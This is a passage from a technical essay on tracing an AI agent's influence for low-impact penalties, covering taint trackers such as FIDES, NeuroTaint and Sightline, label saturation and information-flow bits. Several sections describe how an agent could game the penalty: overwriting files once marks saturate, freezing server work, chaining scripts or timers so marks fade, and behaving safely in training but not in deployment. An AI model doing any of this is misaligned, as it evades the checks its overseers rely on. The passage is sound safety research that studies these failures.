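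APPA keeps a log of the effects of successful tool calls, which is closer to a footprint. The log is separate from the labels, and all branches of the agent's work share it, so an agent can't keep an effect out of the log by causing it in a temporary branch. But the log contains only effects that someone declared for each tool in advance. It also omits calls whose outcome is unclear, such as when the connection fails just after the server sends an email.

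Labels would have to last much longer than they do in most of these systems. In Agent Framework, the conversation's label covers a single run. In the AgentDojo tests of FIDES, the software labeled data each time a tool read it, so files kept no record of earlier influences. Girrens and Wang stored each result with its label and restored both when a later request used the result. This works for the agent's own memory, but files on a server would need labels in the file system, like those in TaintDroid.

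A footprint penalty can't rely on a short list of sinks, as these systems do. They need no check for many calls, such as reading a file, but the penalty has to count every marked object.

Labelling the agent's own output is simpler when measuring a footprint than in FIDES, because everything the agent writes carries its mark by definition. Nobody has to work out which parts of the conversation influenced each output. But when a second language model reads a marked file, it is again hard to tell which of that model's outputs the file influenced. Under FIDES's cautious rule, everything the second model writes for the rest of its conversation would count towards the first agent's footprint, even if the model ignored the file.

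## How accurately can influence through a language model be traced?

Suppose the maintenance agent leaves a one-line note on the server. A reporting agent reads the note along with 19 other files and writes 30 summaries. Under FIDES's cautious rule, all 30 carry the maintenance agent's mark, even if none of them uses the note. At λ = 0.01, this adds 0.30 points to the maintenance agent's penalty. If other models then read the summaries, their output carries the mark too.

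Label creep is hard to avoid in language models because they produce each word using attention, which gives every earlier piece of text a weight and mixes the contents in proportion to those weights. The weights can be tiny but are rarely zero, so almost any part of the conversation could have influenced any part of the output. In an ordinary program, a tracker can identify which variables each instruction reads, but a language model has no comparable instructions to track.

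For a single call, the cautious rule is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in open-source programs and found that only 12–14% of inputs had no visible effect on the output. The rule's errors become more serious when one model's output is another's input, because wrong marks then spread just as correct ones do.

### Regenerating the output from fewer inputs

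Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed keeping only the labels of inputs that mattered. With a single kind of mark, their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on all the documents and keep the output.
2. Set the marked documents aside and calculate how likely the model is to produce the same output from the rest.
3. If the output is almost as likely as before, run the model again on the unmarked documents alone.
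4. Use the new output, without a mark, and discard the old one.

The comparison in step 2 uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives the words of the output. Suppose this average is 0.50 with all the documents and 0.48 without the marked ones. Perplexity rises from 2.00 to 2.08, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used for agents, so the mark can be removed. If the average without the marked documents is instead 0.40, perplexity rises to 2.50 and the output keeps its mark.

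If step 2 gives the wrong answer, the new output may be worse, but its label is still correct because the model wrote it without seeing the marked documents. On questions about news articles, the method removed the label in 57% of the 647 cases where the smaller of two Llama 2 models did not need the less trusted article. But in 23% of the cases where the method removed a label, the model had needed the article. The test on agents had only 40 short conversations. The untrusted document was unnecessary in 20 of them, and the method removed the label in 17 of those with the smaller model and 19 with the larger.

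The amount of computation depends on the number of labels. With only one kind of label, the method needs one extra check and sometimes one extra run. If each of 14 documents has its own label, there are 16,384 possible combinations, although the method can skip many of them. In a test of this size, it found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions.

Using regeneration to measure a footprint changes what is being measured, because the reporting agent would have to write its summaries from 19 files instead of 20. The method also measures dependence rather than production. In one of Siddiqui and colleagues' examples, a trusted and an untrusted web page both give the population of New York, and the answer counts as trusted because the trusted page was enough. Similarly, if the maintenance agent's note repeats what another file already says, the summaries lose their mark, just as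 a counterfactual comparison misses Suzy's throw.

### How NeuroTaint traces influence

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log afterwards, without changing the output, to find out whether untrusted material influenced a consequential action. Its sources are tools that return outside content, such as a web search, and its sinks include tools that send email or run code.

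NeuroTaint first builds a provenance graph with a node for each tool call. The edges record which source a piece of data came from, how NeuroTaint detected the connection, and the confidence of that detection. When the agent saves something to long-term memory, NeuroTaint saves its taint labels with it and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even days later in another session.

When the agent calls a sink, the graph supplies all the source material that could have reached that call. NeuroTaint compares this material with what the agent passed to the tool, starting with the cheapest test:

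- **Exact marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to whatever a source returns, then looks for that string at the sink.
- **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. A match requires this sequence to be at least 15% as long as the shorter text.
- **Shared meaning.** A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A similarity of at least 0.60, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, usually counts as a match.
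- **Shared meaning with a part.** NeuroTaint splits a long source into chunks and compares each one separately, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long web page.

If none of these finds a match, the source may still have influenced the agent's decision, which is the equivalent of an implicit flow in a program. NeuroTaint then replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

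This last test looks for counterfactual dependence by having the judge predict what the agent would have done, rather than by running the agent again. It therefore uses few tokens (word fragments), an average of 457 per question, but its accuracy depends on how well the judge can predict the agent. Because the judge removes sources one at a time, it can miss a source's influence when another source contains the same instruction.

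NeuroTaint can also miss omissions, because it starts from calls the agent made. Suppose a backup agent skips that night's backup because of what it read in the maintenance agent's note. The backup agent makes no call, so NeuroTaint has nothing to examine.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. Material from the source is supposed to influence the sink in only half of the scenarios. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority verdict. They compared NeuroTaint with a FIDES-style baseline that treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence.

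NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms, while the baseline found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of influences found, were 0.928 and 0.522. The baseline scored lower than a detector that flagged all 400 scenarios, which would have scored 0.667.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the baseline |
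|---|---|---|---|
| Source changes the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Agent rewords the content over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No influence, ordinary control | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

The first three rows cover real influences, so higher numbers are better. In the last two, every flag is a false alarm. The ordinary controls show the main weakness of labelling by path. In these 140 controls, the agent uses both a source and a sink but nothing passes between them, yet the baseline flagged 94, while NeuroTaint flagged one.

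NeuroTaint was wrong about all 14 controls in which the output only shared a topic with the source. This would be a serious weakness in a footprint measure, because agents on a server often write about the same things. For example, the maintenance agent's report on the nightly build will resemble a reporting agent's description of the same build, even if the reporting agent worked from its own sources.

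The comparison probably makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. Its developers wrote and labelled the benchmark, and FIDES was designed to block risky actions, not to work out what influenced them. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues raised the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies applied to the controls, the higher threshold may explain some of the low false-alarm rate.

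The methods performed almost identically on two existing benchmarks. They scored 0.994 and 0.993 on the standard version of InjecAgent, and both scored 0.760 on part of ToolEmu, although ToolEmu's labels mark unsafe actions rather than influence.

TaintBench's labels also describe what each scenario was designed to produce, which may differ from what happened. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the scenarios, the share of influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, and the scoring counts those cases as misses.

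The judge's confidence is a number that the language model reports about its own answer, and nobody has checked whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A designer therefore shouldn't multiply a penalty by this number as if it were a probability.

### Reading the model's attention

One common method of tracing influence removes an input and measures how much less likely the output becomes. Xu and colleagues tested this method on prompts that contain the same information more than once. They measured how often it ranked a real influence above an unrelated input, where 50% is chance. With one copy of the information, it did so 93–97% of the time, depending on the model. With two more copies in the prompt, the rate fell to 54–69%, because removing one copy leaves the others.

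Their own tool, Sightline, measures how much attention the model gave each input while producing the output. Attention alone isn't enough to show influence, because a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use. In principle, an input can also influence the output while receiving almost no attention. Xu and colleagues constructed a case in which an input received about two billionths of the attention, yet changing it would have reversed the output. They compare this to a program branch that wasn't taken. None of the 11,746 real influences they examined in Qwen3-8B involved so little attention.

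Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and gives each input a score. To set the cut-off, the researchers take one real influence from each of many software projects and rank them by score. With 999 projects and a target miss rate of 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest score. If new projects resemble the old ones, Sightline will miss at most 1% of real influences on average.

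At this setting, Sightline removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best of seven other methods removed 22–38%. In a test on an agent, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. It can also analyse a closed model's output by running an open model on the same text.

These figures depend on what counts as an influence. Three language models labelled the examples by majority vote, looking for a visible effect of the input on the output. The researchers also reconstructed the input values, because they couldn't run every project with its real data.

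### Checking actions instead

Other systems from 2026 avoid some of this difficulty by checking an agent's actions from outside. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* that a model can't reliably enforce privacy rules from inside a conversation that an adversary can manipulate. Their system, FlowSeal, labels private records by source, and ordinary software checks every call that writes or shares data. A separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records, without seeing the agent's conversation. Across eight kinds of attack, 0–3.3% of the protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of its normal tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

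A footprint tracker could use the same separation so that an agent couldn't persuade the judge to drop a mark. NeuroTaint's judge is more vulnerable to this because it reads the agent's history.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) introduces ProvenanceGuard, which checks whether what an agent has read supports each action it proposes. The tool the agent calls must suit the task, and values such as a payment amount must follow from the user's request or an earlier result. The request must also leave no other equally reasonable action. ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of misaligned runs on one benchmark and 18.7% on another, compared with 44.3% and 32.4% when a model was just asked whether the action was right.

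ProvenanceGuard doesn't trace free text, such as the body of an email, because an agent is expected to write it. Support also differs from influence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A footprint has to include that action.

CausalTrace, presented in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), comes closer to measuring influence. It builds a causal graph of an agent's run, then checks whether a harmful action would have happened without the outside content. The graph has links for data, for trust, and for steps that make later steps possible. Ordinary taint labels can miss this last kind of effect, for example when an agent grants a permission that another program later uses. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) extends such graphs further by recording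 refused tool calls and marking the next call as possibly influenced by the refusal.

### Errors over ten steps

A footprint may pass through many models, and errors accumulate along the way. Suppose the maintenance agent's note influences a file that a second model writes, which influences a file that a third model writes, and so on for ten files. If the tracker misses a share m of real influences at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, then:

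chance that file n still carries the mark = (1 − m)ⁿ

NeuroTaint missed 13 of 200 influences (6.5%) on TaintBench. At that rate, the probability that the tenth file carries the mark is 0.935¹⁰, or about 51%.

Now suppose that all ten models can see the note but ignore it, and each builds only on the previous model's file. The tracker wrongly connects the note to a new file with probability f at each step. A wrong mark then persists, because the next file really does build on the marked one. If the tracker never loses a mark once it has made this mistake:

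chance that file n carries a false mark = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms in 200 controls, so f is 8% and the tenth file has a 57% chance of a false mark. For the ordinary controls alone, the rate is 1 in 140, which lowers that chance to 7%.

The table shows the sum of these probabilities, which is the average number of files marked out of ten. A perfect tracker would mark all ten in the first case and none in the second.

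| Method | Missed per step | False marks per step | Marked if the note influenced all ten | Marked if it influenced none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 0% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Sightline with Qwen3-8B | 1% | 34% | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| NeuroTaint | 6.5% | 8% | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| FIDES-style baseline | 46% | 53% | 1.2 | 9.1 |

Sightline removes about two-thirds of the unnecessary labels in a single call to this model, but after ten steps it prevents only about a fifth of the false marks. NeuroTaint would penalize the agent for seven of the ten files it influenced and for three or four of the ten it didn't.

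These are rough estimates. The TaintBench rates are for whole scenarios, some of which already have several steps, while Sightline's are for single calls. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a tracker that misses one paraphrase may well miss similar ones. If NeuroTaint's misses were perfectly correlated, it would either keep the mark through all ten steps or lose it at the first, and the tenth file would carry it 93.5% of the time instead of 51%.

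A tracker could keep one missed step from hiding everything after it by comparing every file directly with the agent's original note, much as NeuroTaint compares each sink with its original sources. But the text resembles the note less as successive models reword it, and seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses were in scenarios where the agent had reworded the content over several steps.

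## When does everything become tainted, and what does the penalty do then?

A tracker is saturated when nearly every object carries a mark whatever the agent does. Dependency explosion and label creep push systems towards saturation mainly through false marks. But even a tracker that made no mistakes could become saturated, because almost any action has some effect on almost everything that happens later.

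### The saturation argument

*Low impact* rejects a penalty on the number of variables an agent affects because every action has some influence on everything in its future light cone, the region a signal from it could reach at the speed of light. If that region contains N variables, every action receives the same penalty, λN. The penalty then does not change which action is best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

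In the article, this applies even to an agent that decides to do nothing, since the transistors that make the decision move electrons. A taint count differs slightly because an idle agent leaves no marks. Suppose any edit on the server marks all 1,000 files, for a penalty of 10 points at λ = 0.01. An agent that can earn 1 point for a repair will do nothing. It will make a repair worth 12 points, but the penalty is the same whether the repair is careful or careless, so it gives the agent no reason to be careful.

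Saturation might also appear late, according to the article. During training, an agent may have a simple model of the world in which its actions affect only a few things, so the penalty seems to work. Once it has a richer model, in which every action affects everything, the penalty stops influencing its choices. The agent could therefore be safe in training but become unsafe in use, possibly when it is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

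With a taint count, the tracker places the marks, so their number does not grow just because the agent's model improves. But a similar failure could occur if designers test the agent on a small, quiet server and then move it to a busy network, where more programs read each file.

### A lone cell in the Game of Life

John Conway's Game of Life shows how far taint marks can spread beyond real effects. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. Under the rules that Gardner (1970) published, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

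Suppose every cell is dead on a 25-by-25 board whose opposite edges join. The agent brings one cell to life. That cell has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step. Each cell around it has only one live neighbour, so none of them comes alive. From step 1 onwards, the board is exactly as it would have been without the agent.

The marks keep spreading, however. The rule calculates each cell's new value from the old values of that cell and its eight neighbours. If the tracker marks the result whenever any of those nine values is marked, the marked area grows by one cell per step in every direction. Starting from a single marked cell, it is a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t steps.

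| Step | Marked cells | Cells that differ from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 81 | 0 |
| 8 | 289 | 0 |
| 12 | 625 | 0 |

By step 12 the marks cover the whole board, and at λ = 0.01 the agent has lost 6.25 points for a change that lasted one step.

Changes with lasting effects produce the same number of marks. A block, which is a square of four live cells, stays the same unless disturbed. If the agent kills one of the four, that cell has three live neighbours and comes back to life at the next step. But in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) counted 28 other single-cell changes that turn a block into something else. Some single-cell changes to common patterns produce the R-pentomino, which scatters debris over a wide area and sends out gliders, small patterns that travel across the board. On the 25-by-25 board, any of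 these changes would lead to 625 marks by step 12.

### How far real differences spread

Researchers measure real differences with a method called damage spreading. They run two copies of a system under the same rules, with a small change in one copy, and count the cells that differ over time. They say the damage heals if the copies become identical again and spreads if they don't. According to the review *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the idea.

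In a cellular automaton, the rule limits how fast damage (the difference caused by changing a cell) can spread, so marks that follow every input give an upper limit on it. Real damage often stays far below this limit. In *Classification of Cellular Automata based on the Hamming distance*, Alfaro and Sanjuán (2024) changed one cell in a row of 100 and tested all 88 distinct versions of the simplest one-dimensional rules. The difference vanished under some rules, stayed constant or repeated in a cycle under others, and fluctuated chaotically under a third group. Under the rest, it was chaotic for a while and then settled down.

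Arias Noguerales (2026), in *Territorial Conflict as a Cellular Automaton*, turned the board game Risk into a grid in which each cell has an owner and a number of troops. She proved that a change can spread at most 6 cells per step, or 5 in the usual version without dice. In her simulations, lasting irregular behaviour that kept small changes spreading occurred only along stalemated fronts between two owners' territories. Straight fronts stayed within two cells of where they started for up to 500,000 steps. But a tracker that marked everything within 5 cells of a marked cell at each step would cover a 128-by-128 board in 26 steps.

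*The damage spreading transition* (Nahum and Roy, 2026) describes a model that helps to explain the gap between taint and real differences. Each cell in a row computes its next value from its own current value and one neighbour's. If either input differs between two copies of the system, the result differs with probability p. When p is below about 0.645, these differences, called damage, die out. Above that threshold, they can persist for an extremely long time. A taint tracker marks the result whenever either input is marked, which is equivalent to setting p to 1. Its marks therefore spread even in systems where every real difference soon disappears.

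### A threshold for networks

Files on a server do not form a grid, and one file may affect programs anywhere on the machine. A random graph is a simple model of this. Suppose each marked object marks R others on average, and chance alone determines which ones, independently for each link. Let z be the share of all objects that a large cascade of marks eventually reaches. An object stays clean only if none of the objects that link to it has a mark. It has Rz marked objects linking to it on average, and under these assumptions the probability of having none is exp(−Rz). The clean share is 1 − z, so:

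z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

If R is at most 1, the only solution is z = 0, so no cascade reaches a lasting share of a large system. As R increases above 1, the share rises quickly. The table applies the formula to a server with 1,000 files.

| R | Share reached by a large cascade | Files marked | Penalty at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | no large cascade | – |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 176 | 1.76 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 583 | 5.83 |
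| 2 | 0.80 | 797 | 7.97 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 940 | 9.40 |

Below the threshold, one marked file leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) marked files, including itself. That is 2 files at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9.

Some cascades stop early even above the threshold. In this model, the probability that a single file starts a large cascade is also z, so at R = 2 about 20% of single edits mark only a few files. But an agent that edits three unrelated files has a 99% chance of starting at least one large cascade. An agent that works for months will almost certainly reach saturation.

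R is lower for real differences than for marks. If R is 2 for marks, but a program's output changes in only 40% of cases when its input changes, each changed file changes 0.8 others on average. An edit then changes about five files on average, while a large cascade of marks reaches 797 files.

Real servers aren't random graphs. The build script in the earlier example marks 61 other files, but most of those mark nothing further, so the average can still be below 1. A shared file that every program reads has the opposite effect, because it can connect otherwise separate parts of the system.

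Averages from small tests can also mislead. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (Aydogmus, 2026) studied players on a grid who copy their most successful neighbour. In some of these games, a tiny change shrinks on average at each step, but a larger change persists indefinitely. A designer who measured only single edits would wrongly conclude that larger changes also die out.

### Does the butterfly cause the tornado?

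In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. In the standard example, a butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later a tornado forms in Texas. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Park asks whether the flap causes the tornado, and starts from two facts about chaos that seem to conflict.

One is that the tornado depends on the flap. Changing almost anything in the distant past is like rolling the dice again for all later weather. A tornado at a particular place and time is very unlikely, so without the flap, this one would very probably not have occurred.

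The other is that the flap does not make a tornado any more likely. If k is the exact state of the rest of the weather at the time of the flap, then:

P(tornado | flap and k) ≈ P(tornado | no flap and k) ≈ P(tornado)

This is possible because a butterfly can flap, or not flap, in many slightly different ways. Most of these ways don't lead to a tornado, and the proportion that do is about the same whether or not the butterfly flaps.

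Theories of causation therefore disagree about the case:

| What makes something a cause | Does the flap cause the tornado? |
|---|---|
| It raises the probability of the effect | No |
| The effect very probably would not have occurred without it | Yes |
| Small changes to it would greatly alter the effect | Yes, and so does practically every other weather event at the time |

Park concludes that the question has no correct answer. In ordinary life, effects that depend on a cause also tend to be predictable from it, so people never had to decide whether the word "cause" requires dependence or predictability. The concept is useful mainly because it helps people control events, and people cannot prevent tornadoes by managing butterflies whose effects they cannot predict.

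An impact penalty must still either count the tornado as the agent's effect or leave it out. A penalty based on comparison with inaction counts it, along with nearly all later weather, so the penalty saturates in a chaotic system just as a taint count does. A taint tracker would count the same weather by following the short steps from each state to the next. Only a measure based on probabilities would leave the tornado out.

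The forum post *Does butterfly affect?* argues for a measure of that kind, on the grounds that the effect of one flap does not rise above the atmosphere's constant background noise. A commenter objected that Pearl's account of counterfactuals requires holding everything else fixed. The commenter compared chaos to adding a long list of numbers and asking whether the total is odd. Changing any one number from odd to even reverses the answer, so each number makes a difference, but none is more of a cause than the others. A penalty that counts such differences can't distinguish between an agent's options, because every option makes one.

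### Free harm and frozen servers

Once everything is marked, further harm adds nothing to the agent's penalty. Suppose its first edit has led to marks on all 1,000 files and it has lost 10 points. It can then overwrite 300 files belonging to other people without losing any more. The deterrent weakens well before every file is marked. If 80% of files already have marks, overwriting 300 files chosen at random adds only about 60 new marks, so the penalty grows by about 0.60 points instead of 3.

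*Low impact* describes the same problem using the weather. If an agent disturbs the whole atmosphere whatever it does, it incurs no extra penalty for causing a hurricane in a chosen place, because the air molecules would all have moved anyway.

Raising λ does not solve this. It increases the penalty for acting at all, but every action still receives the same penalty. The penalty also has a maximum, λN, while Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the penalty to have no upper limit and the task reward to have one. With 1,000 files and λ = 0.01, the maximum is 10 points, so the agent gains from doing any task worth more than that, however much damage it involves. The designer could add a further penalty each time the agent directly changes a file that is already tainted, so that overwriting would be penalized again. But damage that other programs did on the agent's behalf would still add no penalty.

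Before saturation, the agent instead has an incentive to freeze whatever would spread its marks. Suppose R is 2 on the server. One edit then leads to about 635 marks on average, allowing for the cascades that stop early, and the penalty is about 6.35 points. If the agent first disables 60% of the links between files, which stops most of the server's regular work, R falls to 0.8 and the edit leads to about five marks. Even if the agent has to mark 100 job settings to do this, adding 1 point to the penalty, its total penalty is about 5.3 points lower.

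Anything the agent's marks will eventually reach is vulnerable to this kind of interference, and above the threshold that includes almost all of the server.

*Low impact* calls these stasis incentives and gives more extreme examples for penalties that compare the world with one in which the agent did nothing. An agent might alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. It might also use the paint from a car-painting task to set up a weather-control system, so that its actions in the next task no longer disturb the weather.

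### Coarser variables

One remedy is to count fewer, larger things, but this makes saturation come sooner. On the Game of Life board, for example, the tracker could divide the 625 cells into 25 five-by-five squares and give each square one label. Because cells at the edge of a square depend on cells in the next square, the labels would spread one whole square per step and cover the board by step 2 instead of step 12.

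Coarser variables help more when the designer compares values instead of spreading labels. In Arias Noguerales's model, the number of troops in a cell can change while its owner stays the same, so comparing only owners would ignore many small differences. But a coarse variable can also hide serious harm. If the agent changes one character of a password file, the number of files in the folder stays the same. To choose variables that would reveal the harm, the designer has to judge what matters, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

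Chaos also limits this remedy, because over long enough periods small differences affect the coarse variables too. The tornado in Park's example is a large-scale event, yet it depends on the flap.

### Marks that fade

Marks could also weaken as they spread. Suppose a mark starts at strength 1 and halves each time it passes to a new cell, and the penalty is the sum of each mark's strength when it first appears. On the Game of Life board, 8 cells get a mark of strength ½, 16 get ¼, 24 get ⅛ and so on. The total is about 17, compared with 625 for marks that don't fade.

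In a network, the strength of the marks has to fall faster than their number grows. If each object marks two others and the strength halves each time, every new generation of marks adds as much to the penalty as the one before, and the total keeps growing until no clean objects are left.

One objection to weakening marks with distance is that real effects do not necessarily weaken in the same way. The last domino in a row falls as hard as the first. To overwrite 300 files, an agent could write a chain of ten scripts, each starting the next, with the last one overwriting the files. Each file's mark would then have a strength of 1/1,024. The penalty would be about 0.003 points for all the files and about 0.02 for the scripts, compared with 3 points for overwriting the files directly. If marks fade with time instead, the agent can use a timer to delay the overwriting until the marks have faded.

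### Clearing marks on unchanged values

The tracker could also remove the mark from any cell whose value doesn't change in an update. This works well for the lone cell. At step 1, only that cell changes, from alive to dead, so it keeps its mark and its neighbours lose theirs. At step 2, it stays dead and loses its mark too.

But "unchanged" here means the same as at the previous step, not the same as without the agent. Suppose a dead cell has exactly three live neighbours and is about to come alive. If the agent adds a fourth, the cell stays dead. The tracker clears the cell's mark because its value has not changed, even though the agent kept it from changing. The rule also removes marks from lasting changes. If the agent builds a block, its four cells lose their marks at the next step, and anything that later collides with the block stays unmarked.

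In *Stability of cellular automata trajectories revisited*, Baetens and Gravner (2014) studied a more careful rule for spreading marks, in which a mark passes from one cell to another only if flipping the first cell alone would change the second cell's next value. This stops many cascades. Of the 88 simplest one-dimensional cellular automata, they classified only 23 as ones where marks multiply across an ever-wider region.

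Even so, the marks can differ greatly from the real damage, in both directions:

- Under Rule 38, the real damage stays within a strip of fixed width, while the marks cover an ever-wider area.
- In another automaton, every cell is 0 from the second step onwards, whatever the starting state. The real damage is gone by then, but the marks keep spreading by one cell per step in each direction, because flipping a single cell would still affect its neighbours.
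- Under Rule 22, the edge of the damage moves at about 0.77 cells per step and the edge of the marks at about 0.74, so some real differences lie outside the marked area.

The marks miss some differences because the rule tests one cell at a time. Suppose a program computes a OR b, and the agent has set both to 1. Flipping either one alone leaves the result at 1, so the result gets no mark, even though it would have been 0 if the agent had set neither. This is the same problem as in the example of the two stop signals, except that here one agent sends both.

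### Counting only foreseeable effects

*Low impact* also considers a penalty that covers only the effects an agent can foresee. A lightning strike the agent planned would count, but the effect of its movements on next year's hurricanes would not. This fits Park's point that nobody can use a butterfly to control the weather.

The article objects that such a penalty confuses what the agent knows with what it does, and asks whether releasing a poison would be acceptable if the agent didn't know who would be hurt.

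The answer depends on what "foreseeable" means. Suppose a poison has a 1% chance of harming each of 1,000 people. If the penalty counts only effects that are more likely than not, it is zero, because each person will probably be unharmed. If it adds up the changes in probability, it counts ten expected victims. The second version still excludes a tornado traced back to a butterfly's flap, because the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability.

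That version needs forecasts of what will happen with and without the action, so it brings back the baseline and world model that a taint count avoids. If the agent makes the forecasts itself, it can also lower its penalty by not finding out what its actions will do. More effects also become foreseeable as forecasts improve. Another commenter on *Does butterfly affect?* pointed out that a wing flap makes no difference to today's weather forecasts but could change the odds of a tornado for a sufficiently advanced forecaster. A penalty that worked in training could therefore reach saturation later, as the agent gets better at predicting and more of its effects count.

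## Does measuring bits work better than counting marks?

A taint mark records that something from the agent reached an object, but not how much. Quantitative information flow, a branch of security research, measures the amount in bits. Security engineers use it to calculate how much a program's output reveals about a secret. To measure a footprint, a designer would treat the agent's action as the secret and calculate how much the state of the world reveals about it. A file that ends up the same whatever the agent does reveals nothing about the action, so the 57 unchanged files in the server example would add nothing to the total.

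### Four measures of leakage

Suppose the agent chooses one of eight actions, numbered 0 to 7, with equal probability. The choice takes three bits to write down, but the resulting state of the world depends only on whether it was 0.

Shannon leakage is the average drop in uncertainty about the action X once an observer has seen the record Y:

leakage = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

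The uncertainty starts at 3 bits. If the record shows a 0, no uncertainty remains. Otherwise seven actions remain possible, and the uncertainty is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is ⅞ × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the leakage is 0.54 bits.

Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the record improves an observer's chance of guessing the action in one try. Without the record, the chance is 1/8. With it, the observer is always right when the action was 0, which contributes 1/8, and is right one time in seven otherwise, which contributes ⅞ × 1/7 = 1/8. The total is 2/8, twice the original chance, so the leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

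Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed this measure because programs with similar Shannon leakage can carry very different risks. For example, two programs that each take a secret 64-bit number as input can both have a Shannon leakage of about 8 bits. One prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise, so someone who sees the output can guess the secret at least one time in eight. The other always prints the last eight bits, which leaves a 1 in 2⁵⁶ chance of guessing the whole number.

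Channel capacity is the highest Shannon leakage that any distribution of actions can produce. For a system without randomness, it equals log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes, which is 1 bit here. The agent would reach it by choosing action 0 half the time.

The fourth measure, g-leakage, comes from *Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012). It adds a function g(w, x), which sets how much the observer gains from guessing w when the truth is x:

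g-leakage = log₂ (best expected gain with the record ÷ best expected gain without it)

Suppose action 0 deletes the payroll, so identifying it correctly is worth 7, while identifying any other action is worth 1. Without the record, the best guess is 0, with an expected gain of 7/8. With the record, the expected gain is 7/8 + 1/8 = 1. The g-leakage is log₂ (8/7), or 0.19 bits. Assigning a higher value to identifying the dangerous action has lowered the leakage, because the observer would have guessed that action even without the record.

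Shannon leakage also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent always deletes the payroll, the record adds no new information, so the leakage is zero. Capacity avoids this problem, but because it measures what the agent could do rather than what it did, it stays at 1 bit even if the agent never deletes anything.

### Measuring bits in a running program

Calculating capacity exactly can be extremely hard. For example, a program might read some bits and print them if they satisfy a logical formula, or print "no" if they don't. The number of distinct outputs is the number of solutions to the formula, plus one if any input fails. Calculating the capacity of any such program would therefore let you count the solutions to any formula. That is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, which no known method can do efficiently in every case.

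Practical tools compute an upper limit on leakage rather than the exact amount. In *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, McCamant and Ernst (2008) treated one run of a program as a network of pipes. Each value the program calculates is a pipe, as wide as the number of secret bits the value might hold, and each operation is a junction. The limit on leakage is the most that can flow from the secret input to the public output, which equals the total width of the pipes at the network's narrowest point. Ordinary taint tracking only checks whether any pipe connects the input to the output.

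*Quantitative Information-Flow Tracking for Real Systems* (McCamant, 2008) describes a program that counts the full stops and question marks in a text and prints a row of whichever is more common. For one text it printed eight full stops. A taint tracker marks all eight characters, or 64 bits. The maximum flow is 9 bits, one for the choice of mark and eight for the counter. The text affects the output only through the program's branches (implicit flows), so McCamant's tool needs a record of what each branch might have changed. A programmer marks a stretch of code and lists everything it could write, and the tool connects the branch conditions to everything on that list. Without these annotations, the tool counted one bit for every comparison with a character and reported 1,855 bits.

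McCamant's tool, Flowcheck, handled programs of up to half a million lines. The case studies show how much the narrowest point matters:

| Program | Secret | Bits revealed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship game | positions of the ships | 1 for a miss, 2 for a hit that sinks nothing |
| Remote login | private key | 128 |
| Calendar | one appointment | 12 |
| Image editor, pixelating a picture | picture of 375,120 bits | 1,464 |
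| Image editor, twisting a picture | the same picture | 375,120 |

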